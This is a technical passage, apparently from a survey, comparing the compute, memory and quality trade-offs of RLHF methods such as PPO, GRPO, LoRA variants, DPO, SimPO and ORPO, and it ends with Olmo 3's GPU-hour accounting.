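But the critic's raw prediction doesn't work as a reward. The critic gave longer responses lower scores even when they were just as correct. A policy trained on those scores made its responses 73% shorter within 100 steps, and its validation accuracy fell by 17 points. RFPO therefore corrects the score for length and converts it to a 1 or a 0 with a fixed threshold. It sets both using 512 responses with known results, and the final rule agreed with the automatic check on 93.4% of them.

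Freezing the critic cut the step time by 28%, so a run of 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. Peak reserved memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB, but part of that was memory that had been reserved but unused, since peak allocated memory fell only from 22.0 to 18.9 GB.

The two runs reached similar accuracy. The starting policy averaged 40.0% on four benchmarks, ordinary PPO reached 41.8%, and RFPO reached 41.1%. These results provide little evidence about harder or longer training, because ordinary PPO gained only 1.8 points.

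The savings also exclude the compute used to train the critic. The team trained it during 800 steps of ordinary PPO, which took 901 GPU-hours, plus 38 for validation. Each RFPO run saves 107 GPU-hours, so it would take about nine runs to recover that compute. The same PPO training produced the starting policy, so the extra compute would be smaller for a developer who needed that policy anyway. RFPO is "reward-free" only in its final stage, because the critic had already learned from about 563,000 automatically checked responses.

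A critic can also score a response before it ends. In another pair of runs, the team stopped responses at 4,096 tokens, which left about half of RFPO's training responses unfinished. RFPO averaged 47.6% in validation and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO averaged 46.6% and used 327. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens did slightly better, at 48.3%, but took 388 GPU-hours. The team ran each setup only once, so the differences of about one point may be due to chance.

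Developers often drop the critic because they think it makes training unstable, as well as using a lot of compute and memory. One team reviewed 74 of its own runs to see what made training fail. With several updates on each batch of rollouts, 23 of 29 runs failed. With one update per batch, 8 of 45 failed, and all seven runs of ordinary PPO were stable. The team concludes that large, noisy updates caused the instability, not the critic. The runs also differed in batch size, reward and other settings, so this evidence is only suggestive. Using each batch only once takes more compute, because the policy has to generate new responses for every update.

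### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues studied when the critic's benefits justify its computation. They ran more than 1,200 experiments, mostly on small simulated control tasks, including 96 with language models. The language models were a 3B model that solved math problems and a 4B agent that completed tasks by running commands in a terminal. Both used verifiable rewards.

In each comparison, PPO and GRPO trained on the same total number of rollouts per update. For the terminal agent, GRPO spent 16 rollouts on each task, so a batch of 128 covered only eight tasks. PPO's critic supplied the baseline, so PPO could use one rollout for each of 128 tasks. The table gives the agent's average score on two benchmarks. The two versions of PPO differ in how much they rely on the critic's predictions partway through a response.

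| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, relying less on the critic | PPO, relying more on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 32.0% | 33.8% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 38.8% | 37.5% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 38.5% | 39.1% |

PPO was clearly better than GRPO with small batches, and the two tied with the largest. The critic also saved computation when batches were small. PPO with 128 rollouts scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 H100-hours instead of 342. Those figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 hours to this one run would bring PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's.

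With 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. Removing the critic accounts for only part of this saving, because GRPO also skipped the policy update for groups in which every response got the same reward. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in the terminal runs, which limits how much removing the critic can save.

The math results followed a similar pattern. PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts, while GRPO matched or beat PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096.

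Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points in the direction that would improve the policy fastest. They approximate the expected cosine between the two directions (1 means a perfect match) as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, $\nu$ measures how noisy the estimate is, and $c$ is the match with unlimited rollouts. A critic reduces the noise, but errors in its predictions also reduce $c$.

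For example, suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$, while PPO has $c=0.9$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 1,000 rollouts, the cosine is 0.64 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 16,000 rollouts, it is 0.87 for PPO and 0.89 for GRPO. More rollouts reduce the noise in both methods, but not the bias from PPO's critic.

Longer tasks were noisier. In a simulated running task, GRPO's $\nu$ rose from 144 with five actions per attempt to about 4,000 with 200. A critic may therefore be more useful for long agent tasks than for short answers. The team tested the formula only on simulated control tasks, but the language models' benchmark scores followed the same general pattern.

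The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the GPU-hours are estimates that assume efficient software and no idle time. The critics also had access to reference answers or grading tests that the policy didn't, and preference data usually has no equivalent. That may not matter much, since in math a critic without this information scored within 0.9 points of one with it.

### Reducing the cost of policy updates

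Without a critic, the policy update is the largest remaining training calculation. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) reduces its cost by training on only the first part of each response. Hwang and Kim observed that the first part of a math solution often largely determines whether the final answer will be correct, so updates on the rest may add little.

For each response, PS-PPO randomly chooses a cutoff and runs the update only on the tokens before it. Later tokens are less likely to be included, so their gradients get more weight when they are. For example, if a token has a 25% chance of inclusion, its gradient is multiplied by four. Averaged over many cutoffs, the update equals the full-response update, but each update is noisier.

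With a 7B model, eight responses per prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens, PS-PPO included an average of 128 tokens per response in the update. Its update stage took 1.77 seconds per step, compared with 3.23 seconds for DAPO, a GRPO variant that trains on full responses. S-GRPO ignores some tokens when calculating the loss, but it still took 2.66 seconds because the model has to process the whole response. PS-PPO also used 15% to 17% less peak memory than methods that don't shorten the update, with similar accuracy.

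The saving grows with response length. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, PS-PPO's update took 2.39 seconds, compared with 7.78 for DAPO's. These times exclude generation, which PS-PPO doesn't speed up. If generation takes 80% of a run, cutting the time for everything else by 45% shortens the run by only 9%.

### What a reward model adds

The experiments in *Unlocking the Critic* and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* and the main tests of PS-PPO used verifiable rewards, so they measured the cost of the critic or the policy update but not the cost of a reward model. Hwang and Kim also tested PS-PPO on text generation with continuous rewards and again found lower training time and memory use.

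A frozen reward model takes little compute to run, but it may still need its own GPU. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring responses that have no reference answer. Its method uses a frozen 4B language model as a judge, which describes each response in terms of a few features. A small decision-tree model then turns the description into a range of plausible rewards, and comparisons between responses count for less when the ranges are wide. The baseline, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), trains a reward model to predict such ranges directly.

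UARM needed a fifth GPU for its reward model and 2.6 hours of preparation. Going from four GPUs to five increases GPU-hours by 25% for as long as the run reserves the extra GPU, even if the reward model is mostly idle. The GPU-hours a reward model adds therefore depend partly on whether it fits on GPUs the run already uses.

Range-GRPO also produced better results. Its 7B policy averaged 42.7% on math benchmarks and 56.6% on benchmarks in other subjects, while UARM's averaged 39.1% and 50.0%. The improvement can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the two methods also calculate advantages differently. Range-GRPO also requires extra computation, because at each step the policy writes additional responses that are not used in the policy update. The method uses them to adjust its reward ranges as the policy changes.

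Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning takes more memory and compute than keeping it frozen, because it then needs gradients and optimizer state, as the policy and critic do. *SAVE* (2026) reports that these updates add 12 GB of memory and three hours to a 26-hour run, about 12% more time. A reward model that is as large as the policy and trains on every response needs nearly as much memory and compute as the critic.

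### The cost of a generative judge

A generative judge writes an assessment one token at a time, so each score takes longer than with a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number. However, developers can often use an existing model as the judge instead of training a reward model.

An 8B judge that writes 500 tokens about each 2,048-token response needs about 24% more FLOPs than a scalar reward model of the same size, because it processes 2,548 tokens instead of 2,048. The time difference is much larger. At the peak speed of one H100, the reward model could score the response in about 0.03 seconds, while a judge handling one response at a time would need at least 2.4 seconds to write its assessment.

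Judging many responses at once closes most of that gap. With 64 responses in progress, the judge would take about 0.11 seconds per response, three to four times as long as the reward model. Over 300,000 rollouts, the number in Tulu 3's PPO run, the difference is about seven H100-hours. It would be larger on real systems, which run below peak speed, but probably still small compared with the 448 H100-hours that run took.

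A judge needs 16 GB for its weights and, unlike a scalar reward model, about 19 GB more for the KV cache of those 64 responses.

The format of the judgment also affects how much compute it needs. A judge that outputs only a grade takes little longer than a scalar reward model, while one that reasons for thousands of tokens could take longer than the policy took to write the response. Judges that compare responses in pairs need more calls. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28, whereas scoring each response separately takes eight.

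## How many full copies of the model can be avoided?

Dropping the critic or the reward model avoids one full copy of the model. Developers can also keep every model but store most of the weights only once. With 8B models, full training needs 288 GB for PPO's four copies and 144 GB for DPO's two. Either method can instead train small adapters on a single frozen base model, which needs about 17 GB.

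### What LoRA removes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. If $W$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, usually somewhere from 1 to 128. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,000. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

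For Llama 3.1 8B, rank-16 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices have about 42 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. Only these weights need gradients and optimizer state. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.7 GB. The frozen base takes another 16 GB, so the total is 17 GB, compared with 128 GB for full training.

LoRA saves much less computation. The backward pass must still carry gradients through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them, so it skips only the gradients for the frozen weights. An update therefore needs about $4P$ FLOPs per token instead of $6P$. For PPO with equal-sized models, the total falls only from $22P$ to $18P$, because generation and scoring need as many FLOPs as before. Activation memory also stays roughly the same.

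### One base model for all of PPO

LoRA doesn't change the base weights, so switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model, which is the model that training started from. The run therefore doesn't need a separate copy of it. Similarly, if the critic started as a copy of the reward model, switching off the critic's adapter recovers the reward model.

Santacroce and colleagues call this dynamic LoRA. It cuts PPO from four base copies to two, and they report that it saves about 20% of memory with no loss in performance. Removing two copies should save more than that, since two 7B copies take about 27 GB, or 40% of the 68 GB used by their LoRA run with four copies.

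Their main method, Hydra-PPO, needs only one base copy. It starts from a model with two output layers, one that predicts the next token and one that gives a reward score. A single training stage, Hydra-SFT, teaches both tasks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_R(x,y_w,y_l)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the preferred response, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reward model's loss on the pair, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.1. PPO then adds one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. With both adapters off, one forward pass through the base gives the reference probabilities and the reward together, which saves a scoring pass as well as memory.

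The table gives measurements for Llama 7B on 80 GB A100s, with 800-token sequences. In the joint version, the policy and critic share one adapter.

| Method | Base copies | Batch per GPU | Memory per GPU | Inference per sample | Update per sample | Total time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 4 | 1 | 220 GB (estimate) | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 1 | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s | 18.75 s |
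| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s | 6.47 s |
| Joint Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 67.9 GB | 4.63 s | 0.38 s | 5.01 s |

Hydra-PPO took 65% less time per sample than LoRA-PPO. The whole saving came from inference, while updates were slightly slower. Removing three base copies freed enough memory to process four samples at once, and generating one response at a time uses a GPU very poorly. A system that already generates large batches with a separate inference engine would still save memory but would probably save much less time.

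The 220 GB figure is a rough estimate. Full PPO did not fit on the hardware, so the team scaled up a measurement from a 1.3B model. The estimate includes 101 GB of activations at batch size 1, eight times the figure for LoRA-PPO. LoRA alone should not reduce activation memory that much, so the activation figure may also include gradients or temporary buffers.

### What happened to quality

GPT-4 compared the methods' responses in pairs. Each win rate below is a method's average against all the others, with a tie counting as half a win.

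| Method | Llama 7B, four datasets | OPT 1.3B, two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| LoRA-PPO | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Hydra-SFT | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Joint Hydra-PPO | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Hydra-PPO came first with the 7B model, but its lead over LoRA-PPO is probably smaller than the table suggests. On the summarization dataset, the paper lists a 61.6% win rate for Hydra-PPO, but its head-to-head results work out to 55.9%. Using the head-to-head results for both methods reduces the average lead from 4.8 points to about 3.1. With the 1.3B model, LoRA-PPO was better by 4.3 points. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model lacks the capacity to learn language and reward prediction together, which would also explain why Hydra-SFT did so badly at that size.

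The joint version was the fastest, but with the 7B model it did worse than the supervised baseline. On StackExchange questions it won 40.4% of the time, compared with 55.4% for ordinary Hydra-PPO, and it learned to repeat its answers. It was also highly unstable, and finding workable settings took several attempts. The policy and critic share one adapter, so their updates change the same weights, which the team suspects made PPO's usual instability worse. A second adapter adds only about 1.6 GB, so there is little reason to share one.

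Hydra-PPO also requires the reward model to be the same size as the policy, so developers can't use a smaller one that takes less compute and memory, or a larger one that is more accurate. Hydra-SFT needs preference pairs, so developers can't use ordinary datasets with one good response per prompt for that stage.

### Does LoRA match full training?

Santacroce and colleagues could not compare LoRA with full PPO because full PPO was too expensive for them to run. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made that comparison at Google with three sizes of PaLM 2, a language model, and Gemini Pro, which also takes images. They used a form of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, but kept a value model. They put adapters only on the attention matrices and trained less than 0.1% of the weights for text tasks.

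In the reinforcement learning stage, LoRA's peak memory was 74% to 80% of full training's, and each step ran 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The speedup is close to the 1.2 times predicted by the drop in FLOPs from $22P$ to $18P$. The memory saving is far smaller than predicted. At 16 bytes per trained weight, freezing all four models and training only adapters should cut parameter memory from 36 bytes to about 8. So either most of the measured peak was memory that adapters don't reduce, such as activations, or the full-training runs used an optimizer that needs less memory. Sidahmed and colleagues note that the savings also depend on sequence length and hardware.

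Savings were larger when training the reward model, which involves no frozen copies of other models. Peak memory was 43% to 74% of that used in full training, and training ran 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast.

The table compares full training with rank-16 LoRA adapters in the reinforcement learning stage, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Each cell gives the full-training score first and the LoRA score second.

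| Task | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses | 96.6 / 96.6 | 96.1 / 97.4 | 96.6 / 96.4 |
| Helpful responses | 5.9 / 5.6 | 53.5 / 52.5 | 63.0 / 61.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 48.4 / 31.7 | 77.7 / 79.5 | 87.0 / 86.5 |
| Message summaries | 33.7 / 31.7 | 64.3 / 65.5 | 73.2 / 75.5 |
| Operating a phone interface | 11.7 / 14.6 | 52.4 / 69.4 | 81.6 / 86.4 |

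For the two larger models, LoRA did about as well as full training or better. Sidahmed and colleagues say LoRA fell marginally short on the smallest model, but the gap on Reddit summaries was almost 17 points. LoRA also did worse than full training in visual question answering with Gemini Pro, improving accuracy by 3.9 points at rank 32, compared with 5.5 for full training.

Small adapters may be enough for preference tuning because preference labels contain little information. The label on each pair carries at most one bit, so UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 labels carry at most about 61,000 bits, while a rank-16 adapter for an 8B model has 42 million weights. This comparison is only suggestive, because training also changes how likely the model is to use particular wordings, and a low-rank adapter limits how the weights can change regardless of how many bits the labels carry.

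The Google results are from 2024, before long reasoning runs became common, and they don't cover DPO. They support using LoRA for ordinary RLHF on a reasonably large model, but they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning that runs for thousands of steps to teach the model new skills.

### Fitting DPO on one GPU

DPO has fewer copies to remove, and developers have three ways to shrink what remains.

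**Computing the reference probabilities in advance** removes the reference model from training. DPO needs only the log-probability of each whole response under the reference model. The responses and the reference model don't change during training, so a developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, save the two log-probabilities for each pair, and unload the model. For 61,000 pairs, these take up about half a megabyte.

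Using saved reference-model probabilities instead of loading the reference model lowers DPO's memory for an 8B model from 144 GB to 128 GB, which is still too much for one 80 GB GPU. If the developer also trains in lower precision, at 8 bytes per trained parameter, DPO needs 80 GB with the reference model loaded and 64 GB without it, so only the version with saved probabilities fits.

The computation saved depends on how many passes the developer makes over the data. A single pass still needs $16P$ FLOPs per token position, because the reference model has to read each response once. Three passes need $40P$ instead of $48P$. The developer must recompute the numbers if the responses, the prompt format or the maximum length change. Methods that generate new responses during training, such as PPO and online DPO, cannot use this shortcut.

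With LoRA, the base model with its adapter switched off can serve as the reference model for DPO, as it does for PPO. The model evaluates each pair with and without the adapter, using the same 16 GB of base weights. This also works with online DPO, because the reference model is always available. The base has to be the exact model the developer wants as a reference, so if supervised fine-tuning also used an adapter, the developer first merges that adapter into the base and then adds a new one for DPO.

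**Quantizing the base weights** shrinks the one remaining copy by storing each weight in fewer bits, commonly four instead of 16. The best-known method for training adapters on a quantized base is QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023. At four bits per weight, an 8B model would take 4 GB. In practice it takes about 6 GB, because developers usually leave the vocabulary layers in 16 bits and the software must also store scaling factors.

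Rounding the weights makes the base model slightly worse, and the GPU has to convert them back to 16 bits for each calculation, which takes time. If the policy and the reference share the rounded base, DPO still starts with both log-ratios at zero. Quantizing only the reference would shift them from zero, because the two models would assign different probabilities to the same response before training began. A mismatch can also appear after training if the developer merges the adapter into the original 16-bit weights, because training fitted the adapter to the rounded ones.

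The table applies these options to 8B models with rank-16 adapters. For DPO, one preference pair of 4,096 tokens adds roughly 3 to 8 GB for activations and logits, plus some working space. For PPO, 64 rollouts of 2,048 tokens add 17 GB of KV cache.

| Method | Memory for the models | Does it fit on one GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, full training | 144 GB | No |
| DPO, full training, saved reference probabilities | 128 GB | No |
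| The same at 8 bytes per trained parameter | 64 GB | 80 GB, with little room |
| DPO with LoRA and a separate reference model | 33 GB | 48 GB |
| DPO with LoRA, adapter switched off for the reference | 17 GB | 40 GB, and 24 GB is very tight |
| The same with a 4-bit base | 7 GB | 24 GB |
| PPO with LoRA, four base copies | 65 GB | 80 GB, if it generates fewer responses at once |
| PPO with dynamic LoRA, two base copies | 33 GB | 80 GB |
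| Hydra-PPO, one base copy | 17 GB | 48 GB |

With one shared base model and rank-16 adapters, PPO needs only about 0.7 GB more memory than DPO, rather than twice as much. The extra memory holds the critic's adapter, gradients and optimizer state. PPO still has to generate text during training, so its main disadvantages on a single GPU are the extra time and the memory used by the KV cache.

### Losses that need no reference model

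ORPO and SimPO avoid the reference model by changing the loss. Both start from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses don't look unlikely merely because they have more tokens:

$$\ell_\theta(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

SimPO uses the difference between these averages in place of DPO's log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_w)-\ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

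Here $\gamma$ is a target margin (unrelated to the $\gamma$ in Hydra-SFT). Suppose the preferred response has an average log-probability of −0.6 per token and the rejected one −0.8, with $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy already ranks the pair correctly, but the difference scaled by $\beta$ is 0.5, which only equals the margin, so the loss is still 0.69 and training keeps pushing the two responses apart.

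Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning. Their loss uses the odds of a response, where $p_\theta = \exp(\ell_\theta)$ is its average probability per token (the geometric mean):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta = \frac{p_\theta}{1-p_\theta}$$

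If the preferred response has $p_\theta = 0.6$ and the rejected one has 0.5, their odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference term is 0.51 before weighting by $\lambda$, compared with 0.69 at equal odds. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the supervised term dominates and the preference term adds a mild penalty for the rejected style.

ORPO and SimPO use no reference model, so they need two forward passes per pair instead of DPO's four, as Hong and colleagues point out. The backward passes remain, so total computation falls by 25%, from $16P$ to $12P$ per token position. ORPO can also replace the supervised stage. One pass of supervised training on the preferred responses followed by one pass of DPO needs $22P$, compared with ORPO's $12P$.

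Measured training times roughly agree with the count. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports times for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass over UltraFeedback on four A100s. DPO took 4 hours 20 minutes and SimPO took 3 hours 11 minutes, which is 27% less time, or about 4.6 fewer GPU-hours.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a larger gap with Mistral-7B on two B200 GPUs. SimPO took 1.5 hours per pass through the training data, while R-DPO and α-DPO, two DPO variants that use a reference model, each took about 2.33 hours. Skipping the reference model's forward passes doesn't account for all of SimPO's 36% time saving, so some of it probably comes from differences in software. The comparison doesn't include plain DPO.

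Much of this advantage disappears if the developer saves the reference probabilities. DPO then needs no more GPU memory than SimPO, and the developer can reuse the saved probabilities each time the data is used.

| Setup | DPO, FLOPs per token position | Reference-free loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, one pass | $16P$ | $12P$ | 25% |
| Full training, three passes, saved probabilities | $40P$ | $36P$ | 10% |
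| Ten tuning runs of one pass each, saved probabilities | $124P$ | $120P$ | 3% |
| LoRA, one pass | $12P$ | $8P$ | 33% |

With LoRA, dropping the reference model saves no base-model memory, because the policy and reference already share one copy. It saves a larger share of the computation than in full fine-tuning, because LoRA updates require less of it.

### Drift without a reference

DPO measures each pair against the starting model, so at first every pair has the same loss, however strongly the model favours one response. SimPO doesn't use the starting model, so if the model strongly favours the rejected response, training keeps making large updates until that preference is reversed, even if this takes a large change to the model. Such changes can damage skills that the preference data doesn't cover. ORPO's supervised term gives some protection by keeping the preferred responses likely.

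Cho and colleagues looked for this damage by testing models on math (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-C) after preference tuning. The AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 26.8 | 41.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 32.1 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B | α-DPO | 32.3 | 29.3 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2 | 55.5 | 65.6 |
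| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 22.0 | 53.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | α-DPO | 18.3 | 45.4 | 66.0 |

SimPO followed instructions better than DPO but did worse in math, by 5.2 points with Mistral and 2.5 with Llama. The lack of a reference model does not fully explain the lower math scores, because α-DPO has a reference that mixes the starting model with the current policy, and it scored far lower in math than SimPO. A reference that moves with the policy may restrain it less than a fixed one. These comparisons come from a paper that proposes a rival method, and the math scores appear to be from single runs.

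The improvement in instruction following is also uncertain. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points in Cho and colleagues' tests and by 16 points in Jiang and colleagues' tests. DPO scored 40.3% in the first paper and 32.3% in the second, so much of the larger gap may come from differences in how well each team tuned DPO.

The early results for ORPO have held up less well. Hong and colleagues reported that a reward model scored ORPO's outputs above DPO's 57.8% to 70.9% of the time with 1.3B models. But their DPO baseline was weak, and they could not evaluate the outputs of their Llama-2 DPO model. In later tests by Cho and colleagues, ORPO, which needs less compute and memory than DPO, scored 2.3 to 14.2 points below it on AlpacaEval with all four starting models.

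Drift grows with the amount of training. When Cho and colleagues trained SimPO on random subsets of the data, its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.18 with 30% of the pairs to 0.31 with 70%. Accuracy on unseen pairs also rose, from 61.0% to 72.4%, so some of the drift is the model learning the preferences. Developers who use a reference-free loss usually keep training short and the learning rate low, at or below one millionth in these experiments. They can also save the starting model's probabilities for a few hundred test responses and compare the policy's probabilities with them during training, without keeping a second model in memory.

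## What does preference tuning cost outside the training run?

Comparisons of final training runs leave out the work of making preference pairs, testing recipes and repeating failed runs, which can take far more compute than the final run. For Olmo 3, DPO development took 34 times as many GPU-hours as the final DPO runs, and reinforcement learning development took 11 times as many as the final reinforcement learning runs. Counting development made DPO's advantage smaller as a ratio but larger in GPU-hours.

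### Who labels the pairs?

PPO and offline DPO can use the same preference pairs, so human labeling costs the same for both, and it can cost much more than training. At an illustrative price of one dollar per label, which is probably low for careful work, labeling 60,000 pairs costs $60,000. Tulu 3's PPO run would cost about $900 at the $2 per H100-hour that the Olmo 3 team assumes. At the same rate, a DPO run on 60,000 pairs with an 8B model takes about 19 H100-hours and would cost under $40. A developer who pays for new human labels would therefore save little by choosing DPO over PPO.

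Public estimates of what large developers spend are rough. According to *The state of post training 2025*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, all the tuning of Llama 2 after pretraining cost about $10–20 million and used 1.4 million preference pairs, while Llama 3.1 cost over $50 million. Both cost figures are guesses based mainly on staff and data costs. Even if all the Llama 2 money had gone on preference pairs, they would have cost $7 to $14 each.

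AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. A large language model can judge the responses, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. A reward model can also score several responses to each prompt, with the highest- and lowest-scoring ones used as the preferred and rejected responses, as in the offline DPO runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. DPO is therefore "reward-model-free" only during training, since a reward model may have been used beforehand to label the data.

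For its reasoning models, the Olmo 3 team made 200,000 preference pairs without a judge to score them. Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO on these pairs raised a 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while supervised training on the preferred responses alone lowered it to 64.5. The contrast between the two responses was therefore more useful than the better response alone. However, this approach depends on a strong open model that another developer paid to train, and some labels will be wrong because the larger model doesn't always give the better answer.

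### Making pairs for 60,000 prompts

Suppose an 8B policy writes four 1,000-token responses to each of 60,000 prompts, for a total of 240 million tokens, and an 8B reward model scores them. Generation and scoring each take $2P$ FLOPs per token, so the four responses need $16P$ per token position. One pass of DPO over the resulting pairs also needs $16P$ per position, so making the pairs doubles the total FLOPs.

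The table gives the shortest time each step could take on H100s, given their peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It leaves out the prompts and the time to read the KV cache.

| Step | FLOPs per token position | Minimum H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generate four responses per prompt, 64 at a time | $8P$ | 5.0 |
| Score them with an 8B reward model | $8P$ | 1.1 |
| Or judge them with a 70B model that writes 200 tokens about each | $84P$ | 18 |
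| Train with DPO for one pass | $16P$ | 2.2 |

Real runs take longer than estimated. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with an 8B model took an average of 19 H100-hours per run, compared with the estimated 2.2. Generation also runs below the hardware limit, although larger batches would make it faster than the table assumes. Making the pairs probably takes less time than training on them if a reward model does the labeling, but more if a 70B judge does.

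A developer who downloads a public dataset avoids this work because someone else has already done it. Developers can also reuse a fixed dataset for many runs, such as training ten DPO models with different settings on the same pairs.

### Fresh pairs bring generation back

In iterated DPO, the developer trains on one set of pairs, has the improved policy write new responses, labels them, and trains again. This gives the policy some of the benefit that the Tulu 3 team and Lanchantin and colleagues found in using fresh pairs.

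Splitting the 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000 doesn't change the total amount of generation. But the second and third rounds have to wait for the previous round's training, and their pairs depend on its outcome. Suppose the developer again tests ten settings, and a full set of pairs takes 12 H100-hours to make (about twice the minimum in the table) and 19 to train on. With fixed pairs, all ten runs share one set, and the total is about 202 H100-hours. With three rounds, the runs can share only the pairs for the first 20,000 prompts, so the total rises to about 274.

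Each round also needs new labels, because the old ones don't cover the new responses. Human labelers would have to return for every round, so a reward model or an AI judge is usually more practical.

Iterated DPO still needs less GPU time than reinforcement learning. The policy can generate tens of thousands of responses at once, which uses the GPUs far better than the batches of 64 that slowed down the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues. Iterated DPO also trains on only two of the four responses to each prompt. Sampling, scoring and training take $32P$ FLOPs per token position, compared with $56P$ for critic-free RL with four rollouts per prompt. As the rounds get shorter, iterated DPO turns into online DPO and can no longer generate in such large batches.

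### The full GPU-hour count for Olmo 3

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, May 2026) gives the most detailed public accounting of development compute. It counts GPU-hours on the H100 cluster that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3. The family has 7B and 32B models, each in a reasoning version (Think) and a version that answers directly (Instruct). All four models went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, so the two stages were not alternatives.

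| Model | Final DPO run | RL, training GPUs | RL, generation GPUs | RL hours per DPO hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 145 |
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |

The four final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours. The final reinforcement learning (RL) runs took about 115,000, 69% of them on the generation GPUs. The ratio of RL to DPO GPU-hours ranges from 7 to 145, mostly because the models generated and trained on different amounts of text. The 32B Think run trained on about 18.7 billion tokens and the 32B Instruct run on 564 million.

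The RL and DPO runs differed more in electricity use than in GPU-hours. The final RL runs used about 115,000 kWh, including cooling and other data center equipment, which is about 90 times the 1,300 kWh used by the DPO runs. The generation GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while the DPO GPUs drew 272 to 361. The DPO runs probably used their GPUs inefficiently, so better software might have reduced their GPU-hours further.

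The RL figures for the reasoning models may be too low. The 95,900 GPU-hours for 32B Think equal about 18 days on 224 GPUs, but *Olmo 3* describes about five days of RL for the first release and another 21 days on 224 GPUs for version 3.1. The original 7B Think run took about 15 days on nine eight-GPU nodes, or 26,000 GPU-hours. The table lists 9,760, which may be for the faster repeat of that run. With the longer durations, the final RL total would be about 50% higher.

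Development took far more GPU-hours than any of these final runs:

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development hours per final hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 13 |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 |
| RL, training GPUs | 35,605 | 467,444 | 13 |
| RL, generation GPUs | 79,537 | 830,044 | 10 |
| All stages, including pretraining | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 5 |

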